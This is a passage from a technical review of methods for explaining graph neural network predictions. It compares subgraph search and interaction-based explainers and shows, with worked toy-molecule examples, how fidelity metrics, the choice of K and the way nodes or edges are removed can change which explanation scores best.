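- **The network is injective all the way to its output.** The five-atom classifier is not, because it gives zero both to atom a alone and to atom b alone. Azzolin and colleagues also cite work that questions whether training can produce truly injective classifiers.
- **Any change in probability counts.** A drop from 0.900 to 0.899 is enough to disqualify an explanation. If only the predicted label matters, the proof no longer works, because a small change in probability often leaves the label the same.
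- **The test may remove or alter parts of the graph but not add any.** With additions, there may be no strictly faithful explanation at all, since someone could attach a pattern that the model associates with the other label.

Azzolin and colleagues note in a footnote that one can instead give up strictness and look for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough. If eight of 30 atoms keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value under the changes that matter to a chemist, the chemist has learned something useful about the model. The theorem allows this, but it means that anyone who calls a small set faithful should say how much change in the output they tolerate, and under which changes to the graph. Azzolin and colleagues recommend strict standards for high-stakes uses or where someone might tamper with the input, and consider looser standards more meaningful where tampering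 is not a concern.

The theorem also doesn't cover models that select a subgraph and predict from that alone. In principle, such a model can have a small, strictly faithful explanation. Its selection must stay the same when the rest of the graph changes, and the part that makes the prediction must be injective and receive no information from outside the selected subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues consider these conditions more a guide to designing such models than a working design. They tested one way to block outside information, which is to give discarded edges a weight of exactly zero. This reduced the accuracy of GSAT, one of these models, from 92% to 53% on a synthetic dataset.

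### Searching for connected subgraphs

If single nodes are too small a unit, an explainer can score whole sets of nodes instead. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs. It explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

Each pass starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, the method keeps only the largest piece. At each step, it chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

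$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that earlier passes reached through this removal, and $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph left right after the removal. $C(a)$ counts how often the search has already chosen this removal, so the second term favours removals tried less often, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. In the experiments, the search ran for 20 passes and returned the highest-scoring final subgraph as the explanation.

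SubgraphX scores a subgraph by treating it as a single player in a Shapley calculation, alongside the individual nodes within $L$ edges of it. It samples sets of these nodes and averages how much the model's output rises when the subgraph is added. It keeps excluded nodes in the graph but sets their features to zero.

In the five-atom molecule, the nitro group always adds 6 points, so it scores 6. No other connected set of three atoms scores as high, so SubgraphX can find the best triple. With a limit of two atoms, it can't select the chlorines because they are not connected. The highest-scoring connected pair, the nitrogen and one of the oxygens, scores 3 even though the two atoms add nothing on their own.

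The restriction to connected sets also puts the nitro group first. Without it, the set {a, d, e} would score 7, with 5 points for the chlorines and a one-third share of the 6 points that a, b and c produce together. Keeping only a, d and e gives a score of 5, less than the nitro group's 6. A set's Shapley score includes credit for what the set contributes in combination with other nodes, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the set is sufficient.

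This search is slow. On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, Yuan and colleagues found that SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 16.2 seconds for GNNExplainer. Deleting SubgraphX's explanations lowered the model's predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's. Including distant nodes in the Shapley calculation raised SubgraphX's time to 865 seconds and gave a similar drop of 0.53. Without sampling, it took more than ten hours.

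The search also skips many possible removals, because at each step it considers only 12 nodes, either those with the fewest edges or those with the most. In a separate comparison on 50 molecules, starting with the least-connected nodes took 107 seconds and gave a drop of 0.66. Starting with the most-connected nodes took 22 seconds, but it missed better subgraphs that the slower search found and gave a drop of 0.61.

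A connected subgraph is often easier to read than scattered atoms, but a model may rely on parts that are far apart. For the rule that requires an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, a connected explanation must either include the irrelevant atoms between them or leave out one of the groups.

### Scoring pairs

Another approach is to keep individual scores but add scores for joint effects. MAGE, the explainer that Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, developed, starts with pairs of nodes. For nodes $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other nodes, it calculates

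$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

For each pair of nodes, MAGE measures how much the two add together beyond what each adds separately, and takes a weighted average of this amount over different sets $T$. It also records what each node scores alone. The score of a set is the sum of the values for its nodes and pairs. An optimiser then searches for one or more connected groups with the highest total, within a limit on the number of nodes. It can also search for groups that count against the label.

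In the five-atom example, each chlorine gets 2.5 on its own, and each of the three pairs in the nitro group gets 2. The nitro group scores 6, ahead of {a, d, e} with 5, and the chlorines are the best pair with 5. Both answers are correct. MAGE can show both chlorines because it allows several separate groups, and it finds the best set at each size because it solves a new selection problem instead of taking the top nodes from a fixed ranking.

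However, pair scores give credit to incomplete groups. Atoms a and b get 2 points as a pair, though they add nothing to the model's output without c. The problem grows with group size. If a model requires all six carbons of a ring, the index divides the credit among 15 pairs. Any five of the carbons contain ten of those pairs and receive two-thirds of the credit.

MAGE also changes how the model scores disconnected sets. An ordinary Shapley calculation runs the model on many scattered collections of nodes, which may look nothing like its training data. The Myerson-Taylor index that Bui and colleagues propose runs the model on each connected piece separately and adds the results:

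$$v_E(T) = \sum_{R \in \text{pieces}(T)} v(R)$$

Computing the index requires the model's output only for connected sets, so it takes fewer model queries. On a dataset of sentence graphs, MAGE used about 2,000 queries, while SubgraphX used 255,000. On synthetic graphs with a planted pattern, using this index instead of its ordinary Shapley counterpart raised the overlap between explanation and pattern from an F1 score of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the pattern.

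Adding up the scores of separate pieces assumes that the pieces don't interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule contains both an amine nitrogen and an ether oxygen, and 0 otherwise. In one such molecule, a single carbon joins the two. Without the carbon, the nitrogen and oxygen are separate pieces, so the formula gives 0 where the model gives 1. The Myerson values are therefore 1/3 for each of the three atoms, including the carbon, which has no effect on the model's output. Ordinary Shapley values would be 1/2 for the nitrogen, 1/2 for the oxygen and 0 for the carbon. Bui and colleagues also mention that the index allows interactions among all nodes in a connected piece, whereas messages in a graph network travel only as far as the number of layers permits.

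### Scoring larger groups

*GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores joint effects in groups of any size, with edges instead of nodes as the players. It calculates a group's interaction by taking the Shapley value of the group as a single player and subtracting the values of its individual members. The importance of a subgraph is the sum of the absolute interactions of all groups of two or more edges inside it. The method builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the neighbouring edge that raises this importance the most.

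The sum leaves out single edges, so it gives no credit to contributions that simply add up. The same calculation for nodes would give a set of just the two chlorines an importance of zero, because they are worth 2.5 points each and 5 together and so have no interaction. Yet that set supplies 5 of the molecule's 11 points.

Adding one part at a time is also a poor way to find a group that works only when complete. If the search starts from atom a, adding b brings no gain until c is also present, so the first step gives no basis for choosing b. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the search can be inaccurate and get stuck in local optima, where no single addition helps but a different set would be better.

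The number of possible groups doubles with every additional edge. Ignoring disconnected groups cut the average time on Cora, the network of scientific papers, from 48,242 to 3,154 seconds, still more than 50 minutes. Xian and colleagues tested GISExplainer only on models that label single nodes, where the search starts at the target node. A graph classifier has no target node to start from.

GraphSHAP-IQ, the method from Muschalik and colleagues, computes all the Möbius interactions exactly. For the five-atom molecule, it would give 6 for the nitro group, 2.5 for each chlorine, and zero for every other set. These values describe the classifier's actual rule and are enough to find the best set for any K.

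As with its Shapley values, this requires a linear readout and output layer. Nodes can then interact only when a single neighbourhood contains them all, so the number of sets to check is at most

$$\sum_i 2^{|N_i|}$$

where $N_i$ contains node $i$ and everything within $L$ edges of it. For the 30-atom mutagenic molecule, this reduced the number of model runs from about a billion to 7,693. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs with one or two layers.

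This saves nothing in a brain graph where an edge connects every pair of regions, because every neighbourhood contains all 90 regions. Jena and colleagues cite a proof that calculating exact Shapley values is #P-complete for general cooperative games, so an efficient method that works for every model is very unlikely to exist.

A nonlinear readout causes a different problem, because it can combine information from atoms that are too far apart to exchange messages. Muschalik and colleagues trained two networks with similar accuracy on the Mutagenicity dataset, one with a linear readout and one with a nonlinear one. In the nonlinear network, they found interactions between atoms with no neighbourhood in common. SubgraphX can miss these interactions too, since its Shapley calculation leaves out distant nodes.

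Even an exact list of interactions may be too long to read. Muschalik and colleagues can shorten it by reporting only single nodes and pairs, but this spreads the terms for larger sets over these smaller ones, as in MAGE. The length also depends on which output the list explains. For the brain scan with 60 overactive regions, a list explaining the raw count has 60 terms, one for each region, but a list explaining the label, which comes from comparing that count with 46, has more than 17 trillion terms for sets of 46 regions.

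## How do deletion and retention tests score a top-K set?

Researchers usually check a top-K set, whether it comes from a ranking or a search, by changing the graph and running the model again. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that real datasets rarely come with a known correct explanation to compare the set with. A deletion test removes the set and keeps the rest of the graph, and a retention test does the reverse. Papers report the deletion result as Fid+ and the retention result as Fid-, where "Fid" is short for fidelity. The two tests can favour different sets, and each result depends on how the tester measures the output, chooses K and changes the graph.

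### Fid+ and Fid-

Let $f(G)$ be the model's output for the label it predicted on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the top-K set. Then

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(S)$$

where $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the set and $f(S)$ is the output for the set alone. A high Fid+ means that the output falls a long way without the set, which is evidence that the set is necessary. A low Fid- means that the set nearly preserves the output by itself, which is evidence that it is sufficient. Papers usually average both numbers over many graphs, so a good average is weak evidence about the explanation of any one molecule.

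In the five-atom example, a complete nitro group (a, b and c) adds 6 points and each chlorine (d and e) adds 2.5, for a total of 11. The top three atoms by Shapley value are {d, e, a}. Deleting them removes both chlorines and breaks the nitro group, so the score falls by 11, to zero. Deleting the nitro group, {a, b, c}, leaves the chlorines in place and lowers the score by only 6, so {d, e, a} does much better on the deletion test.

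Retention reverses the order. The nitro group alone scores 6, a loss of 5, while {d, e, a} alone scores 5, a loss of 6. Atom a matters in the deletion test because removing it breaks the nitro group, but it adds nothing to the score in the retention test because the rest of the group is missing.

### Scores, probabilities and labels

The output $f$ can be a raw score, as here, or a probability. Yuan and colleagues also define an accuracy version, which looks only at the predicted label. If the comparison is with the model's own original prediction $\hat{y}$, this version of Fid+ is the share of graphs whose label changes:

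$$\text{Fid}_+^{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, \hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i) \,\big]$$

The label version of Fid- puts $S_i$ in place of $G_i \setminus S_i$.

When the tests compare labels, using the earlier threshold of 5.5 points for "mutagenic", {d, e, a} loses its large advantage on deletion. Deleting either set leaves a score below the threshold (0 or 5), which changes the label, so both sets get a perfect Fid+ of 1. Only the nitro group preserves the label when kept, so only it is perfect on both tests.

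Label-based scores can also miss a real effect. In the earlier brain scan, 46 of the 60 overactive regions are enough for the label "patient". Every top-10 list of overactive regions therefore gets a label-based Fid+ of 0 and a Fid- of 1, even though deleting the ten regions lowers the count from 60 to 50. Yuan and colleagues note that the probability-based version is more sensitive.

The widely used library PyTorch Geometric offers only label-based fidelity (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*). One version compares the new predicted label with the model's original prediction, and the other compares it with the true label. The two versions give the same result when there are two labels, but with three or more, the true-label version misses a change from one wrong label to another. The model's original prediction is therefore the better reference for testing faithfulness.

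Raw scores have a different weakness. Doubling all the weights in a model's last layer doubles every raw score, along with Fid+ and Fid-, but doesn't change the decisions of a classifier that picks the highest-scoring label. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) therefore considers such scores meaningful for comparing explainers on one fixed model but unreliable across models.

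Fid- can also be negative, when the model's output is higher for the set alone than for the whole graph. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SubgraphX had an average Fid- of −0.11 on a dataset of tweets turned into graphs. A set that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 has not reproduced the model's output, because it leaves out evidence against the label. Yuan and colleagues count lower values as better, but Azzolin and colleagues take the absolute value, so the increase counts as a failure of sufficiency.

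### Combining the two tests

One way to get a single number is to subtract Fid- from Fid+, as *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) does. Written out, the difference is

$$\text{Fid}_+ - \text{Fid}_- = f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

The output for the original graph cancels out, so this number doesn't measure whether the set reproduces the original prediction. In the earlier molecule with contributions of +4, +3 and −5, the difference for the two positive parts is 7 − (−5) = 12, although the whole molecule scores 2.

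The characterization score, which *GraphFramEx* (2022) introduced, is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}_-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ are usually equal. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a set can't make up for failing one test by excelling at the other. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) builds the score from changes in the model's confidence instead of changes in labels.

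Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, use only retention but compare the probabilities of all labels. If $p$ holds the original probabilities and $q$ those after retention, their score is

$$\text{GEF} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}, \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. GEF stands for "graph explanation faithfulness", but a higher score means a less faithful explanation. It is 0 when retention leaves the probabilities unchanged and approaches 1 as they move further from their original values.

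If the model was originally certain of its label, GEF equals the probability version of Fid-. The two can differ when there are several labels and the model is unsure. Suppose retention changes the probabilities of three labels from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The predicted label keeps its probability of 0.5, so Fid- is zero, but GEF is 0.34 because the other two labels have swapped probabilities.

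To apply all these scores to the five-atom molecule, we convert its points into a probability with a sigmoid that maps 5.5 points to 0.5. The full molecule then has a probability of 0.996.

| Score | {d, e, a} | {a, b, c} | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+, points | 11 | 6 | {d, e, a} |
| Fid-, points | 6 | 5 | {a, b, c} |
| Fid+, probability | 0.99 | 0.62 | {d, e, a} |
| Fid-, probability | 0.62 | 0.37 | {a, b, c} |
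| Fid+ minus Fid-, probability | 0.37 | 0.24 | {d, e, a} |
| Characterization, probability | 0.55 | 0.62 | {a, b, c} |
| Characterization, label | 0 | 1 | {a, b, c} |
| GEF | 0.61 | 0.36 | {a, b, c} |

(Each entry is rounded separately.) The difference and the characterization score use the same two measurements but disagree about {d, e, a}. Its near-perfect deletion result raises the difference, while its poor retention lowers the characterization score, which is a harmonic mean. When the tests use labels instead of probabilities, a narrow lead for the nitro group becomes the largest possible one.

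### The same names for different tests

Some papers swap the signs of Fid+ and Fid-. *QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) defines Fid+ as agreement with the original prediction when only the top-k nodes remain, and Fid- as agreement when those nodes are removed. *QGShap* (Jena and colleagues) also uses Fid- for the removal of the top-k nodes. The swap is easy to miss because a high Fid+ and a low Fid- are good under either convention.

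The definition of Fid- changes what a bad score means. In a *QGraphLIME* test on wheel-shaped graphs, the explainer ranked the hub first every time, but Fid- was about 0.96. By the paper's own definition, removing the top nodes barely changed the prediction, so they were not necessary. A reader who assumed the usual definition would conclude that the top nodes were not sufficient.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) describes Fid+ as a deletion test but defines it by what happens when the important subgraph is kept. The paper then uses this Fid+ in the usual characterization formula, so if the code follows the printed definitions, a perfect explanation gets a characterization score of zero, the worst possible. The paper's main results use another score. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability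 Evaluation in GNNs* gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid+, although Fid+ tests necessity.

Software can also differ from the published formula. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness* shows that the `top_k setting` in PyTorch Geometric's version of GEF selects node features, not nodes. With `top_k=3` on a set of molecules, it would keep three properties, such as "is carbon", for every atom. If the explainer gives one score per node, the function stops with an error. The code also computes KL(q‖p), while its documentation gives KL(p‖q). In the five-atom example, this raises the nitro group's GEF from 0.36 to 0.76, so the library's values are not comparable with values from the published formula.

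### Choosing K

Because the whole graph is always sufficient, larger sets have an easier time on retention. A score therefore means little without the size of the set, which papers often report as sparsity:

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|G|$ count nodes, so keeping 3 of 30 atoms gives a sparsity of 0.9. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, for example by keeping the same percentage of every graph.

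"Sparsity" also has more than one meaning. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) defines it as the average edge score, so a high value means that the explanation keeps much of the graph. On the Mutagenicity dataset, one of the paper's models had an excellent retention result, with a change of only 0.37%, but its sparsity was 88.66%. Its explanation still contained most of the graph, whereas the same sparsity under Yuan and colleagues' definition would mean a small explanation. The paper gives this result as an example of how fidelity can favour redundant explanations.

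Equal sparsity makes a comparison fairer, but the winner can still depend on the level chosen. In the five-atom molecule, the leave-one-out ranking is a, b, c, d, e and the Shapley ranking is d, e, a, b, c. The changes in points for each K are:

| K | Deletion, leave-one-out | Deletion, Shapley | Retention, leave-one-out | Retention, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
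| 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 11 | 2.5 | 6 |

Higher scores are better for deletion and lower scores are better for retention. On deletion, the leave-one-out ranking does better at K = 1 and 2, and the Shapley ranking does better at K = 3 and 4. On retention, the results are reversed. An author can therefore make either ranking look better by choosing the test and K, and readers can't tell if the paper reports only that K.

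A curve over many values of K makes this kind of selection harder. Yuan and colleagues plot Fid+ and Fid- against sparsity, and *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* averages its difference score over several sparsity levels. An average or an area under the curve can hide the result for the set that a reader sees. Averaged over K = 1 to 4, the Shapley ranking scores better on both tests, with 7.4 against 6.6 on deletion and 6.6 against 7.4 on retention. But if the reader sees three atoms, only the leave-one-out set preserves the label.

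The quantity under the curve matters as well. PyTorch Geometric's function for the area under the fidelity curve uses the ratio

$$\frac{\text{Fid}_+}{1 - \text{Fid}_-}$$

This ratio rises when retention gets worse, because a higher Fid- makes the denominator smaller. Computed on probabilities, the ratio is 2.6 for {d, e, a} and 0.99 for the nitro group, although the nitro group does better on retention. A large area can therefore come from sets that fail to preserve the prediction.

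Azzolin and colleagues calculate their own combined score at 30%, 60% and 90% of the graph and report the best of the three. This is reasonable for comparing models that may need explanations of different sizes. But the best score would be misleading as support for a particular top-K set, because it may come from a set three times as large as the one shown.

A tester can also end up scoring something other than the top-K set. PyTorch Geometric's fidelity function uses the explainer's mask unchanged. If a node has a mask value of 0.6, the retention test keeps 60% of its features and the deletion test keeps the other 40%, so neither removes the node. To test the top-K set, the tester has to convert the scores to ones and zeros first. This conversion can change the results a great deal. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) attributes some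 very low Fid+ values, and the resulting poor characterization scores, to it.

### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues show that all these tests fit one template with two choices. The tester picks a divergence $d$, which measures how much the output changes, and a distribution of allowed changes to the graph. With $R$ as the explanation and $C$ as its complement, the raw scores are

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

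Here $f$ stands for the probabilities of all labels. The graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep the explanation and change the complement, and those drawn from $p_C$ keep the complement and change the explanation. Each score is the average change in output. Azzolin and colleagues convert the scores to $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1 - e^{-\text{Nec}}$, so that both range from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The harmonic mean of these two values is the degree of faithfulness.

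| Score | Tests | Change in output | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | sufficiency | probability of the predicted label | remove the whole complement |
| GEF | sufficiency | probabilities of all labels (KL) | set the complement's features to zero |
| RFid- | sufficiency | probability of the predicted label | delete random edges of the complement |
| Fid+ | necessity | probability of the predicted label | remove the whole explanation |
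| RFid+ | necessity | probability of the predicted label | delete random edges of the explanation |
| PN | necessity | whether the prediction changes | weaken the explanation by its importance scores |

RFid- and RFid+ are the robust versions of fidelity from *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* adopted the term probability of necessity (PN) from causal inference.

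The choice of divergence usually matters less for a perfect explanation, because if the output never changes, every divergence is zero and a perfect result under one is perfect under the others. There is no such guarantee when the allowed changes differ. Azzolin and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, depending on the model and graph, the same explanation can receive scores that differ by the full range of the divergence under two distributions of changes.

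The proof starts with an explanation that is perfectly sufficient under one set of changes. It then takes a second set that doesn't overlap with the first and puts all its weight on the graph that contains the explanation but has the most different output. If such a graph exists, the score moves from one end of the scale to the other. The proof for necessity is similar, but uses a graph that lacks part of the explanation and still gets the same output.

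Because the second distribution is chosen adversarially, the proposition shows only that such a result is possible. But ordinary tests can produce a result nearly as extreme. Suppose the five-atom molecule also has 18 atoms that don't affect the score, so the complement of {d, e, a} contains b, c and these 18. If a test deletes one random atom from the complement, the label changes only when that atom is b or c, so the set passes 90% of the time. If the test deletes the whole complement, the label always changes, so the set always fails.

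Azzolin and colleagues also looked for such disagreements in trained models. Their Motif2 dataset contains artificial graphs, each made of a base, such as a ladder or a tree, with one of three small patterns attached. The pattern determines the label. They scored the sufficiency of explanations from three models that select a subgraph before predicting, called LECI, GSAT and CIGA. One test replaced the complement with that of another graph or removed random edges from it, and the other only removed random edges. They ran both on graphs with familiar bases and on graphs with a new kind of base. The scores, on a scale of 0 to 100 where higher is better, are averages over five training runs:

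| Model | Familiar bases, replace or remove | Familiar bases, remove only | New bases, replace or remove | New bases, remove only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

Changing the type of edit swapped the top two models for both kinds of base. The gaps between those two models are small compared with the variation between runs, so the swaps alone are weak evidence. Changing the test graphs while keeping the same types of edit gave more convincing evidence, because it moved CIGA from last place at 65 to first place at 85.

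The effect varied by dataset. On Motif-Size, a similar dataset, changing the type of edit did not change the ranking, but changing the graphs did. On a dataset of coloured handwritten digits turned into graphs, the ranking was the same in all four tests, but the scores changed, for instance from 72 to 82 for LECI. Azzolin and colleagues also warn that a value such as 0.5 means different things on different scores. They conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the divergence and the allowed changes, and that a bank or other provider could make an explanation look better by withholding them.

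### Padding an explanation

A good necessity score should fall when someone adds irrelevant nodes to an explanation, but Fid+ doesn't. In the molecule with 18 irrelevant atoms, the classifier's score drops by 6 whether we delete the nitro group alone or together with ten irrelevant atoms. Fid- doesn't penalise the extra atoms either, because the classifier's score is 6 on the 13 atoms alone, the same as on the original three. If all 13 were highlighted, a reader couldn't tell from these tests that only three of them matter.

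Proposition 2 generalises this: Fid+, PN and RFid+ do not depend on the number of truly irrelevant edges in the explanation. For Fid+ the reason is that it deletes everything at once. RFid+ deletes each edge independently, say with a probability of 0.3. If the explanation contains $r$ relevant edges, the chance of deleting at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.7^{\,r}$$

and the number of irrelevant edges doesn't appear in the formula.

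Azzolin and colleagues' remedy is to delete a fixed number $b$ of edges, chosen at random from the explanation. If it has $n$ edges in total, the chance of hitting a relevant one becomes

$$1 - \binom{n-r}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

If an explanation has five relevant edges and no others, deleting two edges at random has a 100% chance of removing at least one relevant edge. The chance falls to 57% with ten irrelevant edges added and 21% with 40. According to Proposition 3, a necessity score calculated this way depends on the number of irrelevant edges.

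The number of deletions must not grow with the explanation, or the penalty for adding irrelevant edges disappears again. In a simulation with five relevant edges, Azzolin and colleagues deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the explanation, and the chance of deleting a relevant edge stayed roughly constant however many irrelevant edges they added. If the number depends on the size of the input graph instead, the same explanation can get different results in different graphs. Suppose an explanation has one relevant and one irrelevant edge, and the test deletes as many of its edges as make up 10% of the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one edge, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number of deletions, $b$, as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

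They compared the two approaches on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges:

| Necessity score (higher is better) | Top 30% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Fixed number of deletions | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

RFid+ gives the two explanations nearly equal scores, with the larger one slightly higher, while the repaired score falls by 20 points. The number of deletions was 30% of the average graph size, so in a typical graph the test deleted all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one. With far fewer deletions, between 3% and 10% of the average graph size, Azzolin and colleagues found the same pattern for GSAT and LECI on both Motif2 and a dataset of molecules.

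The repair can also reverse a comparison between sets of equal size. Under full deletion, {d, e, a} scores higher than the nitro group, by 11 points to 6. If the test instead deletes one random atom at a time, the nitro group scores higher, because it loses 6 points whichever atom is deleted, while {d, e, a} loses 2.5, 2.5 or 6, an average of 3.7.

But deleting only a few nodes is a poor test for nodes that can replace each other. In the earlier model, where node p or node q is enough for 10 points and node r adds 1, a test that deletes one node at a time gives {p, q} a necessity score of zero, below the score for r alone. For a molecule with two nitro groups, such a test could reject the atoms that the prediction depends on.

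## How far does the result depend on the way nodes are removed?

Deletion and retention tests can remove nodes in several ways. The simplest is to delete a node together with its edges. The tester can also keep the node in the graph but set its features to zero, replace them with an average, or block the messages it sends. The choice can change the order of the nodes as well as the size of the scores. It also affects whether the altered graph still resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the model's output may change for that reason alone.

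### Four ways to remove a node

In the chain A–B–C, the features are 2, 0 and 1, so their average is 1. The model's score is 15, and the table shows how much it drops when we remove one node at a time.

| Method of removal | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the node and its edges | 11 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Set its feature to zero | 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| Set its feature to the average | 5 | −7 | 0 | A |
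| Block the messages it sends | 8 | 6 | 4 | A |

The results vary most for B. As in the earlier comparison of scores, deleting it has the largest effect and zeroing its feature has none. Replacing its feature with the average gives B a signal it never had, so this form of removal raises the score by 7. Blocking its messages stops B from relaying signals between A and C, but B still receives those signals, and its final state is still included in the readout.

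C already has the average feature, so replacing its feature with the average has no effect, even though C supplies a third of the score. Tests that replace part of an input with a baseline value favour the parts that differ most from the baseline. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) points out this bias, which earlier work had described.

In a molecule, the replacement features may not describe any real atom. With the features used earlier for nitrobenzene, a zeroed atom is not carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, and an atom given the average features is two-thirds carbon. In brain graphs, the features of other regions may still contain information about the removed region.

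### Deletion gives the remaining neighbours more weight

Many graph networks scale incoming messages by the number of edges a node has. Suppose node v averages the messages from its neighbours a, b and c, which are 1, 2 and 6. Each has a weight of 1/3, so the result is 3. If we delete the edges from a and b, the weight of c rises to 1 and the result is 6. If we block the messages from a and b but keep the original weights, the result is 2. So the same two edges seem to hold the result down in one test and push it up in the other.

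Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, call the first operation structural deletion and the second message suppression. When a layer adds up weighted messages, the difference between the two at the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\, \psi_{uv}$$

where $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ is its weight before or after deletion. In the example, this is (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. The whole difference comes from c, the neighbour that nobody removed.

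Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node states:

- **Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message.** This is true of a sum but not of a mean, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- **The weights don't depend on which edges are present.** A graph convolutional network (GCN) fails this condition because it divides each message by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one. GATv2 fails it because its attention weights must sum to one over the edges that remain.

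A graph isomorphism network (GIN) with sum aggregation meets both conditions. The proof goes layer by layer. If all node states agree before a layer, the remaining messages and weights are the same, so the states agree after it too. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a layer can violate both in ways that cancel out.

Di Mauro and colleagues first checked every possible set of removed edges in a small graph, using untrained models. The largest difference in the raw score was zero for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

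### Testing each ranking both ways

An explainer also has to remove edges, at least partially, to find which ones matter. It may therefore build its ranking with one operation while the tester grades that ranking with the other. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. Both give every edge a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1, and average the slope of the output as it opens. The gate acts before the model calculates degrees or attention weights in the structural version, and on the finished message in the suppression version.

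They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of edges from each ranking, under both operations, and calculated the area under the curve of the drop in the raw score. This gives four areas. In the formulas below, the first letter is the operation that built the ranking and the second is the one that tested it, with S for structural deletion and M for message suppression:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

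If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking does best under the operation used to build it. A positive $D$ means only that the structural ranking does relatively better under structural deletion than under suppression, so one ranking may still do better than the other in both tests.

The experiment covered 22 combinations of dataset and model type, drawn from nine graph-classification datasets. For each combination, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models, ten at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. Nine of the combinations used GIN and served as controls. There the two operations differed by less than 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. Two more dropped out because the models gave nearly every molecule in the Tox21 toxicity dataset the same label. That left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2, of which these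 are five:

| Dataset and model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
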